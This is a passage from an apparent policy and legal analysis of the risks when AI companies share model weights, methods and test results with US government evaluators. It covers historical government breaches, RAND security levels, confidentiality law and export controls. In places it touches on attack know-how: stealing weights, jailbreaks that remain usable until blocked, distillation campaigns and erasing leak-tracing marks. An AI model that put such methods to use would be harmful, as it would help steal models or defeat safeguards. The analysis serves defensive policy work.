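The same study cites research finding that, for language models released between 2012 and 2023, the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. If that pace continues, matching a stolen model *t* months later takes 2^(−*t*/8) of the original computation, which is half after eight months and an eighth after two years. A competitor who steals a model therefore has to use it quickly. A stolen method that cuts computation by a factor of *k* is worth about 8 × log₂ *k* months of ordinary progress. A fourfold saving would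 be worth 16 months, unless somebody published or rediscovered the method sooner.

A stolen model can endanger the public after it has lost its commercial advantage. For example, a model that can exploit flaws in a hospital's software stays useful to criminals until the hospital fixes those flaws, even if newer models with working safeguards are more capable.

Test results usually stop being useful to outsiders sooner than other shared material. An attacker can use a jailbreak described in an evaluator's report until the company blocks it, though a weakness that nobody knows how to fix stays useful for longer. Scores for an unreleased model interest investors and competitors until the launch.

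Size also affects how easily each kind of material leaks. Weights take up terabytes, so an agency can watch for large transfers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some of the most valuable methods could leak in an overheard phone call, which a limit on outgoing data would not prevent.

### Foreign intrusion

The breach at the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's personnel agency, is the best documented example of a foreign intruder remaining in an agency's network after the agency had expelled another. OPM learned in March 2014 that hackers were in its network. Its staff watched them for two months and expelled them in late May. A second intruder had already got in by posing as an employee of KeyPoint, a contractor that carried out background checks. According to a congressional investigation, this intruder copied background-check files that summer, personnel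 records in December and fingerprints in March 2015. OPM noticed the second intruder in April 2015.

Hackers stole files on 21.5 million people from an unclassified network at the US Office of Personnel Management. The files included details of people's debts, drug use and foreign contacts, which would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service. The hackers also took 5.6 million people's fingerprints. American officials blamed China.

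Intrusions have continued. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the CIA and at least two other spy agencies discovered a breach that had exposed some of their unclassified information. A source quoted in *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) said the disruption was over and had not affected classified systems. *US Treasury hit with cyberattack hours after CIA breach* (Ancell, 2026) also reports attacks on Treasury and FBI systems, though officials saw no sign of a wider campaign. Data can also be exposed without a skilled attacker. *FBI and Pentagon Staff Records Exposed in Breaches Disclosed Days Apart* (YAC News, 2026) reports that more than 3 million Pentagon personnel records were exposed for nine months, though the outlet is little known and its report deserves some caution.

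These cases are better evidence about ordinary government networks than about classified ones. But a company's trade secrets are not automatically classified, so an agency may well keep them on an ordinary network unless it and the company agree otherwise. The Treasury, one of the departments in charge of pre-release review under Executive Order 14409, is among the agencies that hackers have breached most often.

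### Suppliers and contractors

An agency can also lose material through a company it trusts. Russian intelligence officers broke into the systems of SolarWinds, a Texas firm whose software helps organisations manage their networks. They hid a backdoor in software updates that the firm sent to customers between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed the updates. The attackers then chose a much smaller number to exploit further, including nine federal agencies and about 100 companies. They read emails at the Treasury and the Commerce Department, among others. FireEye, a private security firm, discovered the attack before the government did, when it found the backdoor in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools.

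Four years later, Chinese hackers stole a digital key from BeyondTrust, which provided remote technical support to the Treasury, and used it to reach Treasury workstations and unclassified documents. In both cases the supplier's defences mattered more than the agency's, and an AI company would probably never have heard of the supplier.

Former officials and security experts interviewed for *Federal systems increasingly likely to face accidental AI breach after Hugging Face* (DiMolfetta, 2026) name ageing systems, contractors and agencies' growing use of AI as possible ways into government networks. An AI company can ask which contractors will handle its material, but it can't realistically inspect every firm that supplies those contractors with software.

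### Insiders

Hacking tools are probably the closest precedent for a model that can exploit software flaws. Intelligence agencies develop them at great expense, and anyone who gets a copy can use them. Both the NSA and the CIA have lost large collections of these tools.

In spring 2016 Joshua Schulte, a CIA programmer, copied many of the agency's hacking tools and gave them to WikiLeaks, which began publishing them in March 2017. The CIA's internal investigators estimated that he had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes. Thirty-four terabytes is enough for 17 copies of a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each. The investigators found that staff had shared administrator passwords and that the agency had no effective controls on removable drives. They also admitted that the CIA might never have learned of the loss if the thief had given the tools to a foreign state instead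 of WikiLeaks. A court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison in 2024.

The NSA's loss did more damage. Between August 2016 and April 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published NSA tools, including one that exploited a flaw in Windows. Microsoft had released a fix a month before the Windows tool became public, but many organisations had not installed it. Attackers built the tool into two pieces of malware, WannaCry and NotPetya. WannaCry infected 200,000 computers in 150 countries, according to RAND. NotPetya cost more than $10 billion. The public still doesn't know how the Shadow Brokers got the tools. Investigators separately found that Harold Martin, an NSA contractor, had taken home about 50 terabytes of material over two decades, but they never showed that he passed any of it on.

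These insiders worked at agencies that vet their staff closely and treat secrecy as central to the job, and CAISI and the Treasury are unlikely to be stricter.

### Sharing, departures and disclosure

Material shared between agencies can leak from any one of them, however careful the others are. After the September 2001 attacks, the State Department made many diplomatic cables available on a classified network shared with the military. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an army intelligence analyst in Iraq, copied about 250,000 of them and sent them to WikiLeaks. The State Department had written the cables, but it did not control the computer Manning used. An AI company that shares material with CAISI is in a similar position, because evaluators from other agencies may join the testing.

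Trade secrets could also leak when officials change jobs. Evaluators who have studied several developers' safeguards have the experience that AI companies want to hire. A former official could help a new employer from memory, without copying any files. Confidentiality terms can continue after someone leaves, but a company would struggle to prove that a rival's improvement came from what a former official learned in government.

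Disclosure to Congress or the press may be lawful, and those responsible may see it as a public service. Details of a test of Anthropic's Mythos have already come out this way. At a Senate hearing on 11 June 2026, Senator Mark Warner said, "This tool broke into almost all of our classified systems". He said it had taken hours and attributed the information to General Joshua Rudd, who heads the NSA and US Cyber Command. Associated Press' *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* gives a more modest account from an unnamed official, who said that Anthropic and intelligence agencies had run a joint test in which the model identified certain vulnerabilities within hours. The official cautioned that this didn't mean the model could exploit them in that time.

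The NSA and Anthropic declined to comment. There is reasonably good evidence that Mythos found flaws in highly sensitive government systems, but weak evidence that it broke into nearly all of them. Warner's account is secondhand, and finding a flaw is often much easier than using it to get through several layers of defence.

The flaws give companies a reason to hesitate before putting weights on a classified network. They also give the government a good reason to want early access, since agencies can now repair the flaws before an enemy with a similar model finds them. But the outcome of a sensitive joint test became public through a senator and an anonymous official, and neither Anthropic nor the NSA appears to have announced it.

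### RAND's security levels

RAND's 2024 study is still the usual starting point for discussing weight security. Its researchers interviewed about 30 experts from government, AI companies and the security industry, and listed 38 ways to steal weights. The methods range from a $180 USB cable that lets an attacker control a device to bribery, extortion and a military takeover. Attackers had already used the vast majority of them against real targets. The experts rated how feasible each method would be for different attackers, and judged eight probably out of reach for criminals but feasible for leading states.

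One of the 38 is to find an additional, less secure copy. This matters for sharing with government because a company could spend years securing its own data centre and still have the model stolen from an agency's server.

RAND then defined five security levels (SL1 to SL5) based on which attackers a system at each level could probably stop. Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it.

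| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it requires |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies and most insiders | Software that hinders copying, two independent layers of security |
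| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage, eight independent layers |

RAND considered SL5 unachievable in 2024 and expected that reaching it would require help from the national security agencies. SL5 requires, among other things, protection equivalent to what the government demands for its most sensitive intelligence. Agencies with suitable buildings and vetted staff therefore have a head start on that requirement, but they don't necessarily meet the others, such as strict controls on the suppliers of all hardware and software.

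The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed sharply about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to weights, and some insisted on a few dozen at most. An agency that gave several teams direct access could quickly exceed that number.

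RAND's later work looks at how to get companies to adopt such measures and how to protect methods. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and outlined four options for AI: legally enforced standards, security conditions for selling to the government, certification by industry, and voluntary cooperation. Legal standards with inspections and government penetration tests (authorised attempts to break into a system) would offer the most protection against foreign states but burden companies most. Current American policy is closest to voluntary cooperation, which the researchers expect to provide the least security.

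Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways that information about methods could leak and propose a parallel set of five levels. The 20 experts they consulted rated human leaks as highly feasible for every class of attacker. The main defence is compartmentalisation, or giving each person only the part of the secret that their work requires. Agencies have long practised this, but it is harder to apply to an evaluation, since a tester who knows only one part of a system may miss a weakness caused by how the parts interact.

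### Where companies and agencies stand

Companies' defences appear to fall well short of what would stop a determined state. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3, though it acknowledges that some of Anthropic's measures approach SL4. The SL3 estimate is a broad judgement rather than an audit. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* states that current best practice at frontier AI organisations does not reach SL5. The taskforce wants American companies to be able to implement SL5 within three to six months of deciding to do so. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme with the same goal.

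No comparable public rating of CAISI, the NSA or the Treasury appears to exist. Their security probably differs a great deal. NSA facilities are likely to be better guarded than an AI company's offices, while a small civilian office may depend on department-wide systems that it doesn't run. A company should therefore ask about the particular building, network and staff that would handle its material, since it can't learn much about them from the government's overall reputation.

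The companies' own record is also poor. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and obtained private information about its technology. In March 2026 Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview by misconfiguring its website software, and also mistakenly exposed the source code of Claude Code, its programming tool. In April, on the day Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach the model.

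Rivals can also copy some of a model's abilities without stealing anything from a server. In September 2026 the NSA, FBI and CISA warned that six Chinese AI firms had run large-scale distillation campaigns, in which a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. The targets included Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The agencies called the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted" (Kelley, *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, 2026). These campaigns would continue even if no company gave the government a copy of its model.

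### Model leaks so far

No model is publicly known to have leaked from a government evaluator. The two best-known leaks of advanced models' weights, which RAND cites, came from other recipients.

In February 2023 Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full weights soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a Google-supported study from the British defence think tank RUSI, attributes the leak to human and technical errors and inadequate protection. In January 2024 a model from the French developer Mistral appeared online, and Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. In both cases the developer had given out copies and a recipient released one, so no sophisticated attack was needed. Neither developer had guarded its model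 as closely as companies now guard frontier weights, so the cases are weak evidence of how often a carefully protected copy would leak.

The lack of a known government leak is mildly reassuring at best. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026. If there were exactly 40, each with the same independent chance of a leak, and none leaked, that chance could still be as high as about 7 percent per evaluation at the 95 percent confidence level, because 0.93⁴⁰ is about 5 percent. Most of those evaluations probably didn't involve handing over weights, so the record is even less informative about transferred copies. A leak could also have gone unnoticed or unreported. Hurel and colleagues point out that there is no comprehensive system for publicly reporting misuse of frontier models.

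### Secrets that agencies have kept

Agencies have also kept valuable secrets for a long time. In 1970 James Ellis, who worked at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, realized that two people could communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. His colleagues found practical ways to do it over the next few years. GCHQ didn't reveal the work until 1997, and no earlier leak is known. But academics published the same idea in 1976, so the secret lost most of its value after six years. AI methods are likely to lose their value much sooner.

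Some famous secrets that governments kept from the public still reached Soviet intelligence. Thousands of people knew that Britain had broken German ciphers during the Second World War, and the public didn't learn of it until the 1970s. But John Cairncross, a Soviet agent among the codebreakers, passed decoded messages to the Soviet Union during the war. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb in 1945. John Walker, an American naval officer, sold it cryptographic keys for about 17 years before his arrest in 1985.

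This history suggests that agencies can often keep a secret from criminals and the public for decades, but have much more trouble keeping one from a rival intelligence service. Weights are also harder to secure than a bomb design, which engineers can study on paper in a vault. To test or use a model, an agency has to load its weights onto powerful computers, often ones that many people connect to.

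### The risk that sharing adds

A company that shares nothing still faces some chance of a leak, and sharing material with an agency adds to it. Let *c* be the chance that material leaks from the company over some period, and *g* the chance that it leaks from the agency. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one leak is *c* + *g* − *cg*, so sharing adds *g*(1 − *c*). With illustrative values of 10 percent for *c* and 5 percent for *g*, sharing adds 4.5 percentage points and brings the total to 14.5 percent.

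The two risks probably aren't independent, because a state that can break into an agency may also be able to break into the company. In that case, the extra copy adds less risk. The extra copy adds the most risk when the company has unusually good security or when the agency exposes the material to people who couldn't otherwise have reached it, such as its own contractors.

Pooling material from several companies could make *g* larger. The Congressional Research Service's warning about malicious actors covers cyber-threat data as well as model details, because Executive Order 14409 also creates a clearinghouse for information about AI-related vulnerabilities and threats. If an agency held models from five developers, a spy could get all of them in a single break-in. RAND notes that even the most capable states rarely mount their most elaborate operations, but a store of several companies'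 best models would be an obvious target for one. A careful company's weights would then face the same risk as the rest of the collection.

The NSA's wish for access to "all" models, reported by Nextgov, therefore calls for some caution, although the report doesn't establish that the agency wants copies. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), two sources said in April that the agency was already using Mythos. Some of its offices later seem to have used Mythos 5 without holding a copy.

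Government help could reduce *c*. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion article, argues that companies lack the powers and resources to defend themselves against states. It adds that it would be a "strategic failure" for American leaders to learn of a powerful internal model only after an adversary had stolen it. This is a good argument for telling officials what a model can do, but a weaker one for giving them the weights, since they can learn of a model's existence and abilities without holding a copy.

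Mitch and colleagues suggest that the government give AI developers more access to its penetration testing and staff vetting, and share more intelligence about threats. Some cooperation has begun, according to *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In the example above, such help would have to cut the company's own risk from 10 percent to below about 5.3 percent to make up for the risk added by the agency's copy. But companies shouldn't normally need to give the agency a copy to get this help. Penetration testers can attack a company's systems in place, background checks concern its employees, and intelligence about threats flows from the government to the company.

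Even this help involves sharing secrets. A penetration tester leaves with a detailed list of weaknesses in the company's defences, and that list could be as useful to a foreign spy as a stolen password until the company fixes the weaknesses.

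## Confidentiality terms and what they can enforce

Before sharing anything, a company can ask the agency to accept terms on who may see the material and what they may do with it. Executive Order 14409 directs officials to provide such terms. Section 3(b)(ii), as printed in the Federal Register, makes the government's early access to a covered model subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure. These cover most of what a company would want, but officials decide what is appropriate, and the order sets no penalty if they fall short.

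Section 5(c) adds that the order creates no right "enforceable at law or in equity" against the United States, its agencies or its employees. Most modern executive orders contain a similar clause, so it isn't a sign of hostility to AI companies, and it doesn't affect any rights they have under other laws. A company that wants enforceable terms therefore needs a contract or a statute.

An official's assurance may not be a contract. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947), a government agent had wrongly told two farmers that federal insurance covered their wheat. The Supreme Court let the government refuse to pay, because anyone who deals with the government bears the risk that an official has no authority to bind it. An assurance of confidentiality in a White House email could be unenforceable for the same reason.

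### The August framework's terms

According to Axios, the voluntary framework that the White House finished in August should spell out what the order's list means in practice. The best evidence of its length comes from a lawsuit by Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. On 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office, replied that it was withholding all 30 records it had found, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The accompanying index lists a seven-page document, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". Bot Mutiny is a small site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also covers the refusal. The framework must also explain which models qualify, so seven pages probably leave little room for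 detailed security terms.

People briefed at the White House told Axios that models under review would be kept in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who accessed them. Axios also reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the review, but did not specify whose employees. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff’s Motion* (2026) takes this to mean the company's employees, but cites only Axios. Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) and Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* do not mention the limit.

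If "employees" means government staff, the limit would protect the company's secrets, but if it means the company's own staff, it could keep engineers from improving the model for up to 30 days. The limit appears alongside logs and secure storage, which suggests it means government staff. But Campus Technology relays a Politico report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google asked to continue A/B testing (comparing versions of a model) during development without government interference, so they may have feared restrictions on their own work. The White House accepted that request, so companies can apparently get changes if they ask early, and they have reason to ask what "employees" means.

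A company outside the process can't read the terms before deciding whether to join, because only participants get the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The government withheld the framework partly under FOIA's exemption for classified information, although a White House official had implied in August that it was unclassified. If it is now classified, even a participant may need lawyers with security clearances to check the rules that should protect it.

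### The Trade Secrets Act

The Trade Secrets Act (18 U.S.C. 1905) makes it a crime for a federal officer or employee to disclose trade secrets learned on the job, unless the law authorises the disclosure. An offender faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and must be removed from their job. The Act applies without any contract, so it protects even a company that negotiated weak confidentiality terms.

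Only federal prosecutors can enforce the Trade Secrets Act, and they have rarely done so. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies can't sue under the Act. They can ask a court to block an agency's planned disclosure as unlawful, but only if they learn of the plan in time.

The Act is also poorly suited to some of the most likely leaks. It applies to a person "being an officer or employee", so it is unclear whether it covers an evaluator who has left for a rival AI company. Most contractors' staff are not covered. The Act punishes disclosure rather than carelessness, so if a foreign hacker copies a model from a badly protected server, probably no official has broken the Act.

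### Freedom of information requests

FOIA's Exemption 4 lets an agency withhold trade secrets and any commercial or financial information obtained from a person that is "privileged or confidential". Until 2019, most courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm. The Supreme Court rejected that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*. It held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy.

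The Court didn't decide whether information stays confidential without that assurance, so a company should get one in writing and mark every document. Even an email too informal to create a contract could help.

The government has already used the exemption for AI companies. Bot Mutiny reports that 28 of the 30 withheld records were messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government withheld them partly under Exemption 4, saying the names came from confidential customer lists it had received for national security purposes. Companies have apparently been giving the White House their customer lists as well as access to models. Both the government and the companies wanted secrecy in this case, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the withholding was lawful.

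FOIA's Exemption 4 is weaker for an evaluator's own findings, because the agency didn't obtain them from the company. Courts have let agencies withhold their own writing when it would reveal a company's information. In 2023, a federal appeals court let the Federal Aviation Administration withhold records about Boeing's 737 MAX, including some of the agency's own comments. But a finding alone that a model can break into a certain kind of system might not qualify. FOIA's exemptions also don't authorize an agency to withhold anything from Congress, and a member who learns a secret that way can reveal it in a speech.

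A 1987 executive order generally requires agencies to warn a company before they release material it has marked confidential. Under rules the White House cyber office proposed in March 2026, the marking would normally expire after ten years, according to PolicyRisk's *Cyber Director Outlines Basic FOIA and Privacy Rules*. This time limit is less of a problem because few AI methods are likely to stay valuable that long.

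The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives stronger protection to a narrower range of material. It covers information about cyber threats and defences that a company shares with the government, and agencies must withhold it from the public. The government cited the Act for both the framework and the trusted-partner messages. A report on a jailbreak that helps hackers might qualify, but model weights fit the Act's definitions poorly.

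The 2015 Act is also temporary. According to Protect Democracy, it lapsed for six weeks in autumn 2025 and was due to expire again on 30 September 2026. In August the Senate voted to extend it, but only to 11 December. Material shared while the Act is in force stays protected after it expires, so a company should check that the Act is in force on the day it sends anything.

### Cooperative research agreements

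Federal laboratories can sign cooperative research and development agreements with companies under 15 U.S.C. 3710a. The statute forbids disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the laboratory obtains from its partner. It also lets the laboratory protect, for up to five years, results of the joint work that would be confidential if they had come from the company. This protection could cover the evaluators' findings, where FOIA's Exemption 4 offers the least protection.

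These agreements suit CAISI, which is part of a research agency, better than they suit a Treasury office. It is unclear whether the testing agreements use this statute. NIST described the 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic as memorandums of understanding, a label agencies often use for nonbinding documents. A company should make sure its agreement names the statute.

Companies have successfully sued the government for breaking confidentiality agreements. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims, which hears most large money claims against the government, found that the Air Force had broken such an agreement by disclosing a company's proprietary information about equipment for assembling munitions. But the court may decline to hear a case if the agreement doesn't contemplate money damages. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), an appeals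 court ruled that a State Department employee couldn't sue there over an alleged breach of a promise to keep a mediation confidential, because nothing in the agreement suggested that a breach would lead to payment. An AI company's agreement should therefore state that the government will owe money damages if it breaches confidentiality.

### Disclosure as a taking of property

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that this requirement can apply to trade secrets. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency health and safety data to get its pesticides approved. The agency planned to publish some of the data and use it when considering rivals' applications.

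The Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted each set of data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law then provided | Would disclosure be a taking? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 1972 | No specific promise of confidentiality | No |
| October 1972 to September 1978 | A promise to protect data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
| After September 1978 | Notice that the agency could use and disclose the data in certain ways | No, if the agency kept to those terms |

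The Court refused to treat the Trade Secrets Act as a promise of confidentiality for the earliest data. This is bad for AI companies that rely on the Act alone.

A company could argue that it is in the same position as Monsanto in the middle period, because Executive Order 14409 calls for confidentiality. The government could reply that the company had notice from section 5(c) not to rely on that. The government's argument seems stronger, because the company chose to share its material knowing about both clauses. A signed promise of confidentiality from the government would make the company's case considerably stronger.

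Even a strong takings claim wouldn't stop the disclosure. The Court refused to block the agency's use of the data because Monsanto could seek payment afterwards. The claim also has to concern a deliberate government act, so a court is unlikely to treat a spy's theft of a model from an agency as the government taking the company's property.

### The European Union's confidentiality duty

Article 78 of the EU AI Act gives companies more protection by default. It requires the European Commission, national authorities and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect trade secrets, expressly including source code. Authorities may request only data that is strictly necessary, must take adequate cybersecurity measures, and must delete the data once they no longer need it. The EU's founding treaties also bind officials to secrecy after they leave their jobs, which the American Trade Secrets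 Act doesn't clearly do.

A company can sue the EU for compensation if it breaches a duty of confidentiality, and at least one person has won such a case. In 1973 Stanley Adams, an employee of the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche, secretly told the European Commission about his employer's anticompetitive practices. The Commission later gave the company documents that helped it identify him, and Swiss police arrested him. The European Court of Justice enforced the Commission's duty in 1985, 12 years after Adams's disclosure, by ordering it to pay half of his losses.

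The confidentiality rules in Article 78 of the EU AI Act allow authorities to exchange information with each other, and with regulators outside the EU that have agreed to keep it confidential. They don't entitle a company to inspect access logs or demand proof of deletion. An American company could make these rights a condition of access.

### Terms to negotiate

The table lists nine terms that a company could ask for, and the signs that would reveal a breach of each.

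| Term | What the agreement should require | How a failure would show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted purpose | Staff use the material only to test for named risks | Prompts that don't fit the agreed test plan |
| Named users | Each person on an agreed list has a separate account | An unlisted account, or one account active in two places |
| No copying | Nobody makes duplicates or backups without consent | Unusually large transfers, or a marked copy found elsewhere |
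| No training or reverse engineering | Nobody trains another model on the outputs or tries to reconstruct the design | Thousands of similar prompts, or a later model with the same odd habits |
| Onward sharing | The company approves each new agency, contractor or foreign government in writing | A detail given to only one recipient appears somewhere else |
| Logs | The company can inspect records of access that the agency can't alter unnoticed | Missing periods, or entries that don't match the company's own records |
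| Breach notice | The agency reports a suspected breach within a fixed time, such as 48 hours | The company hears from a journalist or customer first |
| Deletion with proof | The agency destroys all copies and keys by a set date, with a witness | No signed certificate by the deadline, or a forgotten backup |
| Survival | The terms bind successor offices and outlast the agreement | A new office uses the material but doesn't accept the terms |

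Many of these signs appear only if the weights stay on the company's servers. If the company hands over a copy, the agency holds nearly all the evidence, and most of the nine terms depend on the logs.

An agency could reasonably object that its logs contain classified prompts, but the company can check for tampering without reading them. The agency's computer gives each log entry a short digital fingerprint, calculated from the entry itself and the previous fingerprint:

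*hₙ* = *H*(*hₙ₋₁*, *entryₙ*)

Here *H* is a standard function that turns any text into a short code, or fingerprint. Changing even one letter gives a different fingerprint, and nobody can feasibly find another text with the same one. The agency sends the company the latest fingerprint every day. If someone later alters an old entry, every fingerprint after it changes and no longer matches the company's saved copies. If a dispute arises, an inspector with a security clearance can read the entries. This method doesn't reveal access that the system never recorded, so the company also needs to know that staff can't reach the model without going through that system.

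A company can help trace a leak by making tiny changes to the weights, different for each recipient, that barely affect the model's answers. Ten yes-or-no changes would be enough to distinguish 1,024 (2¹⁰) copies. But a thief could erase simple marks by compressing the model or training it further, so the company would need many more than 10 changes, and a leaked copy without a mark wouldn't clear an agency of suspicion.

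The term on onward sharing needs particular care because CAISI's agreements let evaluators from across the government take part, and a promise that covers only CAISI may not bind other agencies' staff. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed sharing models with foreign governments as unresolved in October. The company should name the agencies allowed to take part and have each of them sign.

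Officials also have good reason to resist a complete ban on sharing. If a test shows that a model can shut down a certain kind of hospital equipment, they need to warn hospitals quickly, and a company shouldn't be able to delay the warning to protect its launch. The agreement could let officials disclose the flaw and its fix immediately while keeping the prompts and the model's design confidential. It should also leave officials free to report wrongdoing to Congress or an inspector general, because federal law protects such reports regardless of any confidentiality agreement.

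Confidentiality protections are easier to preserve across administrations in a contract than in an executive order. The next president could revoke Executive Order 14409 in a day, and the present administration can rewrite its unpublished framework. But a valid contract binds the United States, whoever is in office. In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking promises to savings banks, even though Congress had since changed the law. The contract should provide that its confidentiality terms continue after either side ends the testing. Otherwise, an agency could cancel the agreement and keep what it had learned without a contractual duty to keep it confidential. Those terms probably couldn't stop another part of the government from using its regulatory powers.

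### Why damages can't restore secrecy

A court can order the government to pay for a leak, but it can't make people forget what they have learned. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court observed that someone whose trade secret reaches others "has lost his property interest in the data". The payment would cover part of the secret's value, and competitors would still have the secret.

The company would probably recover only a small part of its loss. It has to discover that the agency was the source of the leak, prove a breach and persuade a judge to put a value on a secret with no market price. If it has a 50 percent chance of discovering the source, then a 50 percent chance of proving the breach, and a court would award 40 percent of the loss, the expected recovery is 10 percent of the loss before legal fees. These numbers are illustrative, but the expected recovery would be low under most plausible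 assumptions.

If the testing was classified, the evidence in a lawsuit over a leak may be classified too. In *General Dynamics Corp. v. United States* (2011), a contract dispute over a cancelled stealth aircraft, the Supreme Court held that when state secrets prevent a court from resolving such a dispute, it should leave the parties as they were. Under that rule, an AI company whose model had leaked would get no compensation.

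The breach at the Office of Personnel Management shows how little victims can receive after a leak from government. In 2022 a court approved a settlement of $63 million, about $3 for each person whose files the hackers took, though only those with financial losses could claim. The victims could at least sue under the Privacy Act, which doesn't cover companies.

The threat of damages may not make an agency much more careful, because a permanent Treasury fund often pays court judgments instead of the agency's own budget. A fixed penalty charged to the agency would be a stronger incentive, but agencies would resist it, partly because federal law forbids them to promise money that Congress hasn't provided.

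Only the parties to a confidentiality agreement can collect damages under it. If criminals use a leaked model to attack a hospital, the hospital and its patients can recover nothing under the contract. A company deciding whether to give a government agency a dangerous model should consider that harm too, even though no court would make the agency pay for it.

Written terms can still help against a third party that obtains the secret. A strict agreement with the agency is good evidence that the company took reasonable steps to protect the secret, as trade-secret law requires. If an American rival obtained a leaked training method and knew where it came from, the company could seek a court order under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 to stop the rival from using it. Such an order would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or the anonymous users of a file-sharing network.

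## Legal powers the government keeps after a company cooperates

A confidentiality agreement limits what officials may do with the material a company gives them, but it doesn't stop the government from restricting the model itself. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, although Anthropic had given officials access before release. No court has decided whether export law allows such controls, so a company that cooperates has to assume they could be imposed again.

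### How export law could reach a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of goods, software and technology that have both civilian and military uses. BIS, the department's export control office, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. These rules cover most things that are in the United States or come from it, with exceptions such as published software. BIS keeps a list of sensitive items that need a licence for particular destinations. Companies can send most unlisted items to most countries without a licence.

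If a company in San Francisco shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer on a work visa, the law treats this as an export to Canada, even though the technology never crosses a border. This is called a deemed export. The rule doesn't apply to American citizens or permanent residents, but AI companies employ many people who are neither, and some of them work with model weights every day.

BIS usually adds an item to its list by publishing a regulation. It can also send a company an is-informed letter, which can impose a licence requirement immediately, even for an unlisted item. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly for chips and chipmaking equipment going to China. It doesn't publish them, and they often come before broader public restrictions. The law firm HSF Kramer's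 *License to model* (2026) reports that BIS is using the letters more often and sent Nvidia one in 2025.

Wilfully violating export law can lead to a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison. A company that considers a letter unlawful therefore has a strong reason to comply before challenging it.

### The two grounds Commerce cited

Bloomberg published Commerce's letter to Anthropic four days after the company received it. The letter required a licence before any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, could receive or use the two models. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in the letter.

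Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act covers emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. According to the text on FindLaw, Commerce can impose interim controls on them, for example by "informing a person that a license is required". That is almost exactly what an is-informed letter does, which makes this provision the best support for Commerce in the statute. But the power covers only technology that the government has identified through a process that includes public comment. In 2018 Commerce asked for comments on a list of possible emerging technologies that included AI, but asking for comments on a whole field doesn't identify a technology within it. The government doesn't appear to have published any finding that clearly covers Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

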